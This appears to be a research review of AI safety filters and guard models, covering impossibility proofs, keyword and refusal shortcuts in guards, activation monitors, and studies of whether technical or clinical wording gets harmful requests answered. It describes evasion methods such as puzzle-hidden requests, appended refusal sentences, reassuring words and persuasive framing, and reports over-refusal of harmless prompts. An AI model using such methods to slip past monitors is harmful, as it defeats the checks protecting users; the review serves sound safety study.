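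Infinitely many mistakes can also be very rare in practice. For any pattern of ordinary use, some finite set of texts accounts for, say, 99.99% of what the model produces. A filter could pass the permitted texts in that set and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden text and would block a permitted one less than 0.01% of the time. The proof gives no method for finding out which texts in the set are permitted.

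But an attacker doesn't follow the pattern of ordinary use. If a share α of uses is hostile, each hostile use succeeds with probability σ, and each success does at least λ of harm, the expected harm per use is at least α × σ × λ. Suppose a model answers ten million requests a day, one in 10,000 is hostile, and half of those succeed. The model gives 500 harmful answers a day, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake on other requests. Amer and colleagues recommend that rules for such systems specify an acceptable error rate for a given kind of use and adversary, instead of requiring that harmful outputs never occur.

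Perfect enforcement is easier for some rules about actions. If an AI agent must never delete a certain file, a monitor that sees every action before it happens can block the deletion without having to predict from a program's text what the program will do. But if the harm comes from a person reading an answer, the monitor still has to judge the answer before the person sees it.

### Filters that have less time than the model

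Even if a perfect filter exists, running it may take too long. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be protected by any filter that runs much faster than they do. Operators usually want a filter that uses little compute, and a filter as powerful as the model may itself need checking.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard one, the solver gets a number r and a large number n, the product of two secret primes p and q, and must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the primes has to square r about t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle can use p and q to find the answer quickly.

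A sender can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. When a language model writes an innocent question, random bits decide which word it picks at each step. The sender replaces those bits with the puzzle and the harmful request, encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Encrypted text looks random, so the question looks like any other innocent one. The receiving model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can't detect the hidden request.

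The theorem requires innocent prompts to be varied enough to hide a message in, which is realistic for a popular chatbot. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues construct this model for the proof. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that attacks which seemed artificial have become real before, as when a thief used a flaw thought to be only theoretical to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. If the model and the sender share a secret key, the result also covers filters with as much computing time as the model.

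Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that check answers. For any model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. For this proof they also construct the standard of harm, which counts an answer as harmful because of the message hidden in it. They note that if harm is easy to recognise, filtering answers is trivial.

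They conclude that external filters can't make AI safe and that a model's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. The theorems support only the narrower claim that no filter of this kind can protect every possible model. They don't show that filters must fail on the models companies actually use, or that training a model to refuse harmful requests would work better.

These proofs also don't imply that a reworded request will get past a filter. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the filter can't detect the harmful request without solving the puzzle, and in Glukhov and colleagues' proof, it lacks the code. A request in clinical language is still readable, and a toxicologist would usually recognise what it asks for. If a filter misses it, the cause is what that filter has learned, and no theorem rules out a better filter.

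*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) tested several models partly on indirect cybersecurity requests with a harmless-looking framing, such as education or analysis. The share of harmful answers fell as the filters' query budget, a measure of how much checking they could do, rose from 1 to 16, then levelled off above zero up to the largest budget of 64. The paper interprets this as evidence that limited filters can't reduce harm below some minimum. But giving the same filters more queries doesn't test what a differently trained filter could do, so the minimum may apply only to the filters tested.

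## Do today's safety classifiers judge the wording or the request?

A guard model can learn to rely on wording if wording alone separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones. Researchers test for this by rewording a text without changing its content and checking whether the model's verdict changes.

### Keywords in guard models

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, studied the training data of WildGuard, an open guard model. A language model had written many of the example prompts, and it tended to repeat itself. The harmless prompts were usually questions and the harmful ones were usually commands. To find the words most closely tied to each label, the researchers calculated a score for every word w and label y:

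LMI(w, y) = P(w, y) × log( P(y | w) / P(y) )

The logarithm works much like a naive Bayes weight. Multiplying it by P(w, y), how often the word and the label occur together, favours common words, which a guard has the most chances to learn from.

Tasawong and colleagues then tried what amounts to a good-word attack. They took the 100 words most typical of harmless prompts in a guard's training data and appended more and more of them to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard, a guard model from Nvidia, eventually let through 135 of the prompts, and WildGuard let through 20. Without the added words, they would have let through about 40 and 5 respectively, judging by their normal error rates on the same benchmark.

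The attack worked, but much less well than it had on spam filters. After it, NemoGuard blocked about 15% fewer harmful prompts and WildGuard about 2% fewer, whereas Lowd and Meek's naive Bayes filter had blocked 63% less spam after a comparable attack. These guards have a keyword bias, but they don't rely on keywords alone.

The bias also causes false positives. When given meaningless strings of words typical of harmful prompts, the guards were more likely to block longer strings. To correct for the bias, Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its keywords. They treated WildGuard's score for the shuffled version as an estimate of the keywords' influence and subtracted it from the score for the original.

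Without any correction, WildGuard caught 93.6% of harmful prompts across six benchmarks (its recall), and 69.2% of the prompts it blocked were harmful (its precision). Correcting fully for words typical of harmful prompts raised precision to 75.0% but lowered recall to 86.3%. Correcting for words typical of harmless prompts lowered precision to 65.1% and raised recall to 95.0%. Keywords carry some information, so a guard that ignores them makes new mistakes, as Jorgensen and colleagues found when their spam filter ignored good words.

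### Refusals as a sign of safety

Some guards also check the main model's responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, and none of the refusals is labeled harmful. In GR-Train, the training data for a family of guards called GuardReasoner, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful. This pattern arises because developers often generate harmless responses with models trained to refuse and harmful responses with models that lack this training.

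The labels are reasonable, since a plain refusal does no harm. But a response can refuse and then give harmful instructions, and WildGuard's training data has no examples of this. Refusals make up 82% of the harmless responses and none of the harmful ones. A naive Bayes filter trained on these counts would give refusal a weight of minus infinity, which no other evidence could outweigh.

Feng and colleagues tested how far nine guards from six families had learned this pattern. They added a one-sentence refusal to each of 282 harmful responses. They tried three refusals and counted a failure if at least one changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that were not refusals, such as an irrelevant fact. The table shows the failure rates when the added sentence came at the start of the response. Its last column shows the result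 of a repair described below.

| Guard | Control sentence | Refusal | Refusal, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 0.7% | 37.7% | 2.9% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 5.0% | 21.7% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 5.7% | 16.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 4.6% | 18.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.3% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 5.0% | 8.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.9% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
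| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.3% | 5.6% | not tested |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 3.6% | 4.9% | not tested |

WildGuard had caught only 67% of the original responses, so adding a refusal got more than half of the ones it had caught past it. For the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals did only about two percentage points worse than the controls. But the refusal's position matters, as on another test set, a refusal at the end of the response got 24% of harmful responses past the larger Llama Guard 3.

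The two Nemotron guards were trained on Aegis2, a dataset whose developers added 5,200 harmless responses that handle harmful prompts in varied ways, such as explaining the danger or suggesting an alternative. The guards' failure rates were close to those of the controls. This suggests that broader training data helps, but the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not train the same model on both kinds of data.

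WildGuard responded to more than individual words. Complete refusals changed its verdict more often than incomplete ones, and a fragment that shared several words with a refusal but refused nothing never changed it. WildGuard seems to detect that the writer is declining and to give this too much weight as a sign of safety.

To repair the guards, the researchers gave each attention head and neuron an on/off switch. They trained the switches to divide each guard into a part that gives correct verdicts and a part that reproduces the mistakes, then deleted the second part. This removed at most 8.6% of the components. The mean failure rate of the seven repaired guards fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while their accuracy on unmodified responses hardly changed. The repair also worked for refusals in the middle or at the end of a response.

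However, Feng and colleagues tested the repaired guards with the same three refusals they had used to find the faulty components. Like Lowd and Meek's test of retraining, their test doesn't show what happens when an attacker looks for new wording.

### The same request, stated less plainly

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how much four guards' decisions depend on whether a request states its aim bluntly or only implies it. The study took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. AI judges and human annotators checked that the three versions asked for the same thing. Karne set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard flagged.

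| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

Gemma 4 31B, the open Google model that the guards were supposed to protect, had the same weakness. Given eight chances to answer each version, it answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and the guards missed between 153 and 321 of these. A guard is most useful when the main model fails to refuse, but here both tended to fail on the same requests.

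To check whether the indirect requests were simply milder, Karne had the answers graded against the original requests. Two AI graders agreed that the model had given a harmful answer to 297 of the 344 indirect requests, so the indirect wording still obtained harmful help. This result doesn't show that a guard should block everyone who uses such wording, because some people ask the same indirect question for a harmless reason.

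Karne also tested whether bluntness itself causes Qwen3Guard to flag a request. He calculated the average difference in the guard's internal activations between the blunt and indirect versions, then added it to the activations while the guard processed indirect requests. The guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%, although their text had not changed. A difference calculated only from harmless requests had nearly as strong an effect, so the guard was treating bluntness itself as evidence of harm.

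Training can weaken this association. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of bluntness, it caught 89% of answered requests, up from 24%.

Rewording a request affects the verdict less if its aim stays obvious. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check instructions to AI agents. The instructions were varied with typos, four AI-written styles and a human paraphrase. These changes flipped general-purpose guards' verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo did. Translating the instructions into another language had a larger effect. Register changed false positive rates slightly, but in no consistent direction. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one small guard's rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0.

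The most likely explanation for the different results is that Karne deliberately made the aim less explicit, while an ordinary paraphrase usually does not. If so, a register shift should get past a guard mainly when it obscures what the sender wants. Academic prose can obscure this, but a toxicology question written in academic prose can also make its aim explicit.

Guards that check responses can be inconsistent too. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give an example in which one guard scored two ordinary refusals with the same meaning 0.98 and 0.41, on a scale where 1 is safe. They tested six open guards on responses and AI-written paraphrases of them. When a guard was confident that a response was safe, a paraphrase changed its verdict in fewer than 1% of cases. But when it was confident that a response was unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed its verdict in 36% to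 75% of cases, depending on the guard.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, which cut their average rate of changed verdicts by 44% to 81%. The results were less clear for styles the training had not covered, including legal language. In the larger Llama Guard 3, the share of changed verdicts fell from 58% to 37% for responses it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% for those it had confidently rated safe.

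### Single words and refusal

Trained refusal also depends on individual words. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models (0.8 to 27 billion parameters) by adding one alarming but irrelevant word to the end of harmful prompts that the models had sometimes answered. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. The largest model could nearly always pick out the stray word when asked in a separate chat, but its refusal rate still rose the most.

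To find out what the words had in common, the researchers combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each with one alarming word and one neutral word. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reply and subtracted the neutral version from the alarming one. They then divided the difference for prompt p and word pair w into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

μ is the same for all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I depends on the combination of the two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the difference and B for only 15%. So different alarming words shifted the model's activations in much the same direction.

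A shared direction could accompany refusal without causing it, so the researchers changed the activations directly. Adding 1.5 times μ while a model processed the original prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Subtracting the same amount while it processed prompts containing an alarming word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed refusal by at most 2 points. Since the prompts stayed the same in each comparison, the shift in activations must have caused the change in refusal.

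Zhang and colleagues also replaced the most alarming word in harmful prompts with a gentler synonym. They could do this for 64% of the prompts, and the refusal rate fell by 8 to 23 points. But the share of responses that a guard model rated harmful rose by at most 0.04. The refusal rate counts only explicit statements that the model won't help, so a response not counted as a refusal can still redirect the user or leave out the dangerous part.

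Some of the fall in refusal may also have come from changes to the request, because the replaced word usually named the harm. A separate AI model compared the prompts before and after the change and judged that only 58% still asked for the same thing. For those prompts, refusal fell by only 1 to 11 points. A second, more lenient AI judge accepted 71%, and the result was nearly the same for prompts that both judges accepted. So the wording itself affects refusal, but the effect is smaller than in the original figures.

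Wording also affects whether models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers replaced the most alarming word in harmless prompts that most of the models had wrongly refused, refusal rates fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. They still fell by 5 to 19 points when the stricter judge found the meaning unchanged. Much of this sensitivity to wording therefore causes over-refusal without preventing any harm.

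### Guessing which words reassure a model

The researchers also tried to guess which words would make Qwen3.5-4B less likely to refuse. They chose 24 words from six categories, including words that suggest a professional, educational or fictional purpose. No category clearly lowered refusal when they appended its words to prompts, and one raised it by 7.5 points.

They then used the shared direction to score 71,583 words. The ten words at the reassuring end lowered refusal of harmful prompts by an average of 19 points compared with neutral words. Most of the ten described a style of writing, which none of the researchers' guesses had done, and the model typically answered in that style.

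Passive attacks on spam filters could backfire in the same way, as random dictionary words did. In both cases, measuring the classifier's responses revealed words that guessing had missed. But the scan needed access to the model's activations, whereas Lowd and Meek's active attacker needed only the filter's verdicts. The scan's results transferred only partly to the other seven models, whose word rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76.

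The failed guesses show that a single word suggesting a professional purpose did not make this one small model more likely to treat a request as safe. Zhang and colleagues did not test whole requests rewritten in a professional register, which changes far more than one word, or detailed claims about who the sender is.

### Monitors inside the model

A model might recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. Some researchers therefore build monitors that use the model's activations instead of its reply. These researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator would use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false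 positive rate.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 monitors on 15 open models. On prompts similar to the training data, every monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. But a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so a high score on such prompts is weak evidence that a monitor judges the request rather than its wording.

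The researchers then used 2,248 reworded prompts. Most were harmful requests made to look more acceptable, and the rest were harmless requests made to look suspicious. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. To compare the monitors fairly with the model, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. One monitor, Latent Guard, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts.

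| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Word counts | 24% |
| Trained probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |

Latent Guard did much better just before the reply, but it was probably detecting the model's decision to refuse. The researchers checked this with prompts that one model refused and another answered. A monitor that responds only to the request can't match both models' decisions. The researchers rated how well the monitor's scores matched those decisions, with 0 meaning that it responds only to the request. Latent Guard's rating was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. A monitor that follows the model's decision is less useful as a safeguard because it tends to miss harmful requests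 that the model would answer.

At the end of the request, the monitors mostly reflected its wording. A probe trained at that point performed about as well as an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples, although it performed better on persuasive arguments.

Results from other experiments conflict on how much such probes depend on keywords. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after highly predictive words were removed. A probe with no useful information left would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in more than 90% of pairs, so removing the words must have done more than hide the clues. It may also have removed part of the request.

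*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) replaced words with synonyms in 820 prompts, which lowered its probes' AUROC by only 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. The probes also beat a word-counting classifier by at least 10 points in most tests. However, a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.995 in one scenario, so a probe that doesn't depend on keywords can still learn an irrelevant feature such as length.

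### Persuasive framing

The reworded prompts included 750 harmful requests wrapped in an argument that made them seem legitimate. The median model refused 5% of these, compared with 65% of requests with surface changes such as slang, misspellings or technical terms. When Llama Guard 3 had flagged the plain version of a request, it flagged the wrapped version only 11% of the time.

Llama Guard 3 still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones, but the framing moved the harmful prompts' scores below its threshold, a problem like the one in the heart-failure experiment. A lower threshold would also block many harmless requests, since one that flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts flagged 37% of the reworded harmless ones.

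The low refusal rate also overstates how much harmful help the models gave, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for standard phrases. An AI model labelled a sample of replies from three of the models. Of the 45 replies to framed requests that the search had counted as answers, only 4 gave harmful help. Of the 39 it had counted as refusals, only 17 were refusals, and many of the others apologised and then partly helped. WildGuard's training data lacks replies that refuse in this way and then give harmful help.

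### Open and closed models

Feng and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Karne tested only open-weight models. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar also tested Jev, a closed classifier that TypeSafe developed and offers as an online service. At the matched false positive rate, Jev caught 67% of harmful reworded prompts, more than any of the monitors. But persuasive framing still changed its verdict on 46% of the requests it had caught in plain form. A closed classifier can therefore share this weakness, though we can infer little from Jev about the classifiers that protect the most widely used chatbots.

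The size of an open model doesn't reliably predict how much wording affects it either. In the three guard families that Feng and colleagues tested in two sizes, adding a refusal fooled the smaller guard more often than the larger one, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, replacing the most alarming word in harmful prompts lowered refusal by 20 points in the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters but only 8 points in the one with 27 billion. However, adding an irrelevant alarming word affected the larger model more, raising refusal by 49 points, compared with 38 in the smaller one.

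Even the largest guard in Karne's study, gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 120 billion parameters, missed 153 of the 344 softened requests, though the other guards missed more. Outsiders could run some of these tests on closed models. Zhang and colleagues point out that adding or replacing words requires only the model's replies, which researchers can collect through ordinary paid API access.

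## Does academic or clinical language get harmful requests answered more often?

Technical vocabulary does seem to get harmful requests answered more often. In the best direct test, from 2024, all eight language models answered more harmful requests when the requests used technical terms. There is much less evidence about academic and clinical language that goes beyond technical terms. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 appear relevant, but most of them either change more than the language or measure something other than whether models give harmful help.

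Zhang and colleagues found that adding a single word suggesting a professional purpose didn't make a small model more willing to answer. Someone who rewrites a whole request can also change its register, claim a profession or state a purpose, and models may react differently to each.

### Technical terms

For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected 440 potentially unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. They had GPT-4 rewrite every request in several styles, including slang and technical terms. In other versions, GPT-4 added a persuasive argument, such as an endorsement from experts. The table shows how often each model substantially helped with the original requests, and by how many percentage points that rate changed for three of the rewritten versions.

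| Model | Original requests | Technical terms | Slang | Expert endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +19 | +12 | +60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +15 | +3 | +52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +10 | +5 | +27 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +10 | +9 | +27 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | +17 | −4 | +61 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | +13 | −4 | +38 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | +16 | −11 | +20 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | +8 | 0 | +16 |

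Technical terms raised the rate by 13.5 points on average. With 440 requests per version, chance alone would rarely shift a rate by more than about 7 points, so even the smallest increase is probably real. Slang raised the rate by only about 1 point on average and lowered it in three models. GPT-4 wrote both the technical and slang versions, so rewriting alone doesn't explain why technical terms worked.

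Expert endorsement had a far larger effect, about 38 points on average. But an endorsement gives the model a reason to answer, which a change of vocabulary does not. It also differs from the sender claiming to be an expert. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse, reuses these rewrites and likewise classifies technical terms as style and expert endorsement as persuasion.

Xie and colleagues judged every answer against the original request, so if GPT-4 had accidentally turned a harmful request into a harmless one, an answer to the harmless version shouldn't have counted as help. But a technical version may also state its aim less plainly, and Karne found that indirect wording gets past both models and guards. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of indirect wording from the effect of the register.

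The benchmark also defines "unsafe" broadly. It includes a request for help drafting a lease, because some developers may not want their models to give legal advice, as well as requests about weapons and terrorism. A higher average rate therefore needn't mean more help with the worst requests. The models are also more than two years old, and Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *SORRY-Bench* now lists the benchmark as saturated. I think the result is good evidence that technical vocabulary could weaken refusals in 2024, but it doesn't reliably show how much it does so today.

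### Scientific papers as arguments

Ge, Kirtane and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Prompts Disguised as Scientific Language*, used text closer to real academic writing. They had GPT-4o summarise published papers on stereotypes as evidence that stereotypes are beneficial, which misrepresents the research. They then gave various models this summary and an instruction to continue a conversation in a strongly stereotyped way. GPT-4 rated the bias in each reply from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

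The average score ranged from 1.09 for GPT-4 to 3.26 for Gemini. Without the summary, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model both scored 0, and two older kinds of jailbreak hardly raised their scores. The method failed on Claude and OpenAI's o1, which didn't produce the summary. Ge and colleagues checked 100 of the ratings by hand, and their own ratings agreed well with the originals.

These scores measure how prejudiced a reply is, so they don't show whether the same approach would get a model to explain, for example, how to make a weapon. The researchers also tried a related version with invented papers about the benefits of toxic language, but it too measured offensive language rather than dangerous instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the toxicity of the replies was 0.58 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for a model from Cohere, but only between 0.04 and 0.22 for the other four models.

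Ge and colleagues also changed the summary in three ways to find out what made it persuasive. Removing the authors' names lowered GPT-4o's bias scores, as did removing the journal and conference names. But simplifying the summary so that schoolchildren could understand it raised the scores slightly. None of these changes made much difference to GPT-4o-mini.

In the one part of the study that tested register separately, scientific style didn't help and may even have hindered the requests. Citing respectable sources did help with GPT-4o, and a sender can do that in any register. The results suggest that the danger lies in the argument and the authority behind it, although the study's title places it in scientific language.

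As a defence, the researchers tried rephrasing the whole prompt without changing its meaning, with more mixed results. GPT-4o's score fell from 1.71 to 1.01, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 2.59 to 2.74 and the large Llama model's from 2.30 to 2.63. The exact wording may therefore matter for GPT-4o, but the other two models responded to the argument however it was phrased.

Invented research worked about as well as real research. For GPT-4o, Ge and colleagues report that switching to invented papers raised the average bias score from 1.71 to 2.56. But the scores for the four types of bias in this average range from 2.12 to 2.37, so the average can't be 2.56. It should be about 2.25, which is still an increase.

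### Harmful requests framed as engineering

Bugaud (2026) claims in *Unpredictable Safety* that five open-weight models helped more often when a prompt presented harm as an engineering or optimisation problem. The study covers seven areas, from human trafficking to surveillance, with 20 scenarios in each. Every scenario has an analytical version, which asks the model to identify the harm, and an operational version, which asks for help committing it. Each model answered each version three times. One of the five, Google's Gemma 3, also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much harmful guidance it contained.

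Bugaud counts a rating of 3 or more as compliance. The table shows the rates for the operational prompts, along with the open models' rates under a stricter cut-off of 4. The last column comes from a repeat of the study on five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Area | Open models, 3 or more | Open models, 4 or more | Closed models, 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
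| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Science fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 16.4% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 9.4% |

In these figures, models refuse some kinds of harm much more reliably than others, but we can't tell whether engineering language causes the difference. Each scenario has only one operational wording, so no model received the same harmful request both with and without engineering language.

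Bugaud's most striking example comes from the labour study, where the open models complied with 0% of requests about exploiting migrants but 84.4% of requests about monitoring workers, which the prompts presented as workplace management. Many employers monitor their staff legally, so a model could easily treat these two harms differently even if both requests used the same style. The higher figure may also rest on very few scenarios. It matches 38 out of 45 responses, and five models answering three scenarios three times each would produce 45 responses.

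Bugaud considers engineering language and claimed roles the most natural explanations for this gap, because the prompts being compared mention the same harms and fall under the same laws. That may be true of the analytical and operational versions of a single scenario, but this gap is between two sets of operational prompts about different subjects. Bugaud also says that federal trafficking law covers the exploitation of migrants, while worker surveillance is unregulated.

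Differences in the law could also explain much of the wider pattern. The four areas with the lowest rates all have dedicated criminal statutes and agencies to enforce them, while science fraud and surveillance, which have the highest rates, do not. Bugaud chose the areas partly because they differ in this way, and acknowledges that the law, the vocabulary and the training data could each account for the results.

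Claimed roles also make the effect of language harder to isolate. After the experiment, one person sorted the 140 operational prompts by framing. About 47% used engineering language, but 81% claimed a role, such as that of an official or manager, and many did both. Prompts about surveillance and science fraud tended to combine a role with engineering language. In the areas with low rates, prompts mostly claimed a role and named the crime in plain legal terms. So the subject, the use of engineering language and how plainly the request was worded all changed together.

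Researchers could test the claim about engineering language by removing that language or the claimed role from the same prompts and checking whether the rate falls. Bugaud proposes part of this test as future work. Until someone runs it, the claim is a plausible hypothesis. Xie and colleagues' result makes it somewhat more plausible, since they compared technical and plain versions of the same requests.

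The closed models complied much less often with the same prompts, which combined engineering language with claimed roles. Their compliance rates across the seven areas averaged 12.6% for GPT-4.1, 9.0% for GPT-5.2 and between 0.2% and 1.2% for three Claude models. Bugaud accessed these models through GitHub's Copilot, a coding tool that adds its own instructions and filters, so some of the refusals may have come from Copilot rather than the models.

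### Clinical notes and medical vocabulary

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, June 2026) contains one of the few tests of clinical language that rewrite the same message. The researchers wrote 653 messages about mild or ambiguous distress, each in six versions. In one example, a person describes "feeling emotionally unsettled lately", and the documentation version is a clinical note that begins "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty". The researchers gave all the versions to seven small open models.

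The researchers measured how far each reply interpreted the person's state of mind. Restrained replies offer support without assuming much, while interpretive ones infer feelings or problems that the message doesn't mention, and the most extreme come close to a diagnosis. This is a reasonable concern for a mental-health chatbot, but it doesn't show how often models comply with harmful requests. The researchers deliberately left out crises, self-harm and attempted jailbreaks, so the models had nothing to refuse.

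On this measure, clinical language had a large effect. The share of interpretive replies rose from 35% to 96% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 54% to 96% in the smallest Qwen model. The main text gives 0.63 and 0.46 for the documentation versions, which look like increases over the original wording but don't exactly match the appendix. Across all seven models, the documentation version multiplied the odds of an interpretive reply by about six. Merely mentioning a mental health support setting had no significant effect.

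Part of this may be sensible behaviour. The original message comes from someone describing their own feelings, while the note seems to come from a clinician writing about a patient, and a clinician may well want an interpretation. The note also mentions "subtle emotional distress", which goes slightly beyond the original message. The study shows that clinical register can change how a model interprets its task. Whether it also makes a model more willing to help with something harmful is a separate question.

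In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found no comparable effect when they varied only medical vocabulary. They asked eight models about treatments and provided summaries of the relevant clinical trials. One question was "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" in technical language and "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" in plain language.

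Yun and colleagues tested whether models contradict themselves when a patient asks if a treatment works and then if it doesn't work. The two answers reached the same conclusion 71.5% of the time with technical vocabulary and 71.9% of the time with plain vocabulary. Even when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the answers agreed only about 76% of the time in either style. The differences between the styles were not statistically significant.

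The technical and plain questions may still have received different answers, because Yun and colleagues compared answers within each style and then compared the two agreement rates. A model could consistently give different advice to patients who use plain words and still have the same agreement rate for both styles. The models also received identical trial summaries in both conditions, which leaves less room for vocabulary to affect the answers. And the plain question above is less specific than the technical one, since uterine carcinosarcoma is a particular type of womb cancer.

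The study is still a useful check on the idea that medical terms make models more compliant in general. If they did, we might expect models to go along more readily with whatever a technical question implied, but the models in the study didn't. None of the questions was harmful, though, so the result isn't evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests.

### Claiming to be a doctor

*Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 11,712 prompts about food, most of which mentioned an eating disorder. Some asked for food recommendations or meal plans, including very restrictive ones, and others asked whether the user was allowed to eat a particular food. In 624 prompts, the user claimed to be a doctor specialising in eating disorders.

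The clinicians the researchers consulted thought such claims were realistic, because people with eating disorders sometimes hide their symptoms or present a request strategically to get unsafe advice. Pucci and colleagues conclude that models are more accommodating when a user claims professional authority, but only one of the three models seems to support this. Qwen 2.5 answered 94% of the prompts from supposed doctors without refusing, compared with 48% of those without a false claim. The other two models answered the supposed doctors less often.

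Even Qwen's increase probably has another cause. The supposed doctors asked only for recommendations and meal plans, whereas most of the other prompts were requests for permission to eat something. Qwen answered 96% of requests for recommendations and meal plans but only 41% of requests for permission. To make the comparison fairer, the last column of the table, calculated from the published counts, leaves out the requests for permission.

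| Model | Claims to be a doctor | No false claim, all requests | No false claim, recommendations and meal plans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 48% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 16% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 43% | 29% |

For similar requests, claiming to be a doctor made almost no difference to Llama and slightly lowered the rates for Qwen and Gemma. The match still isn't perfect, because every prompt with the doctor claim mentioned an eating disorder and some of the prompts in the last column don't. Settling the matter would require testing otherwise identical prompts with and without the claim. The study doesn't support the conclusion that claiming to be a doctor gets more requests answered.

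Counting answers also doesn't measure harm. Some of the requests were ordinary, and a specialist might have good reasons to ask for a sample meal plan. If a model accepts a user's claim to be a specialist, answering may be the right decision, but the model can't check that claim.

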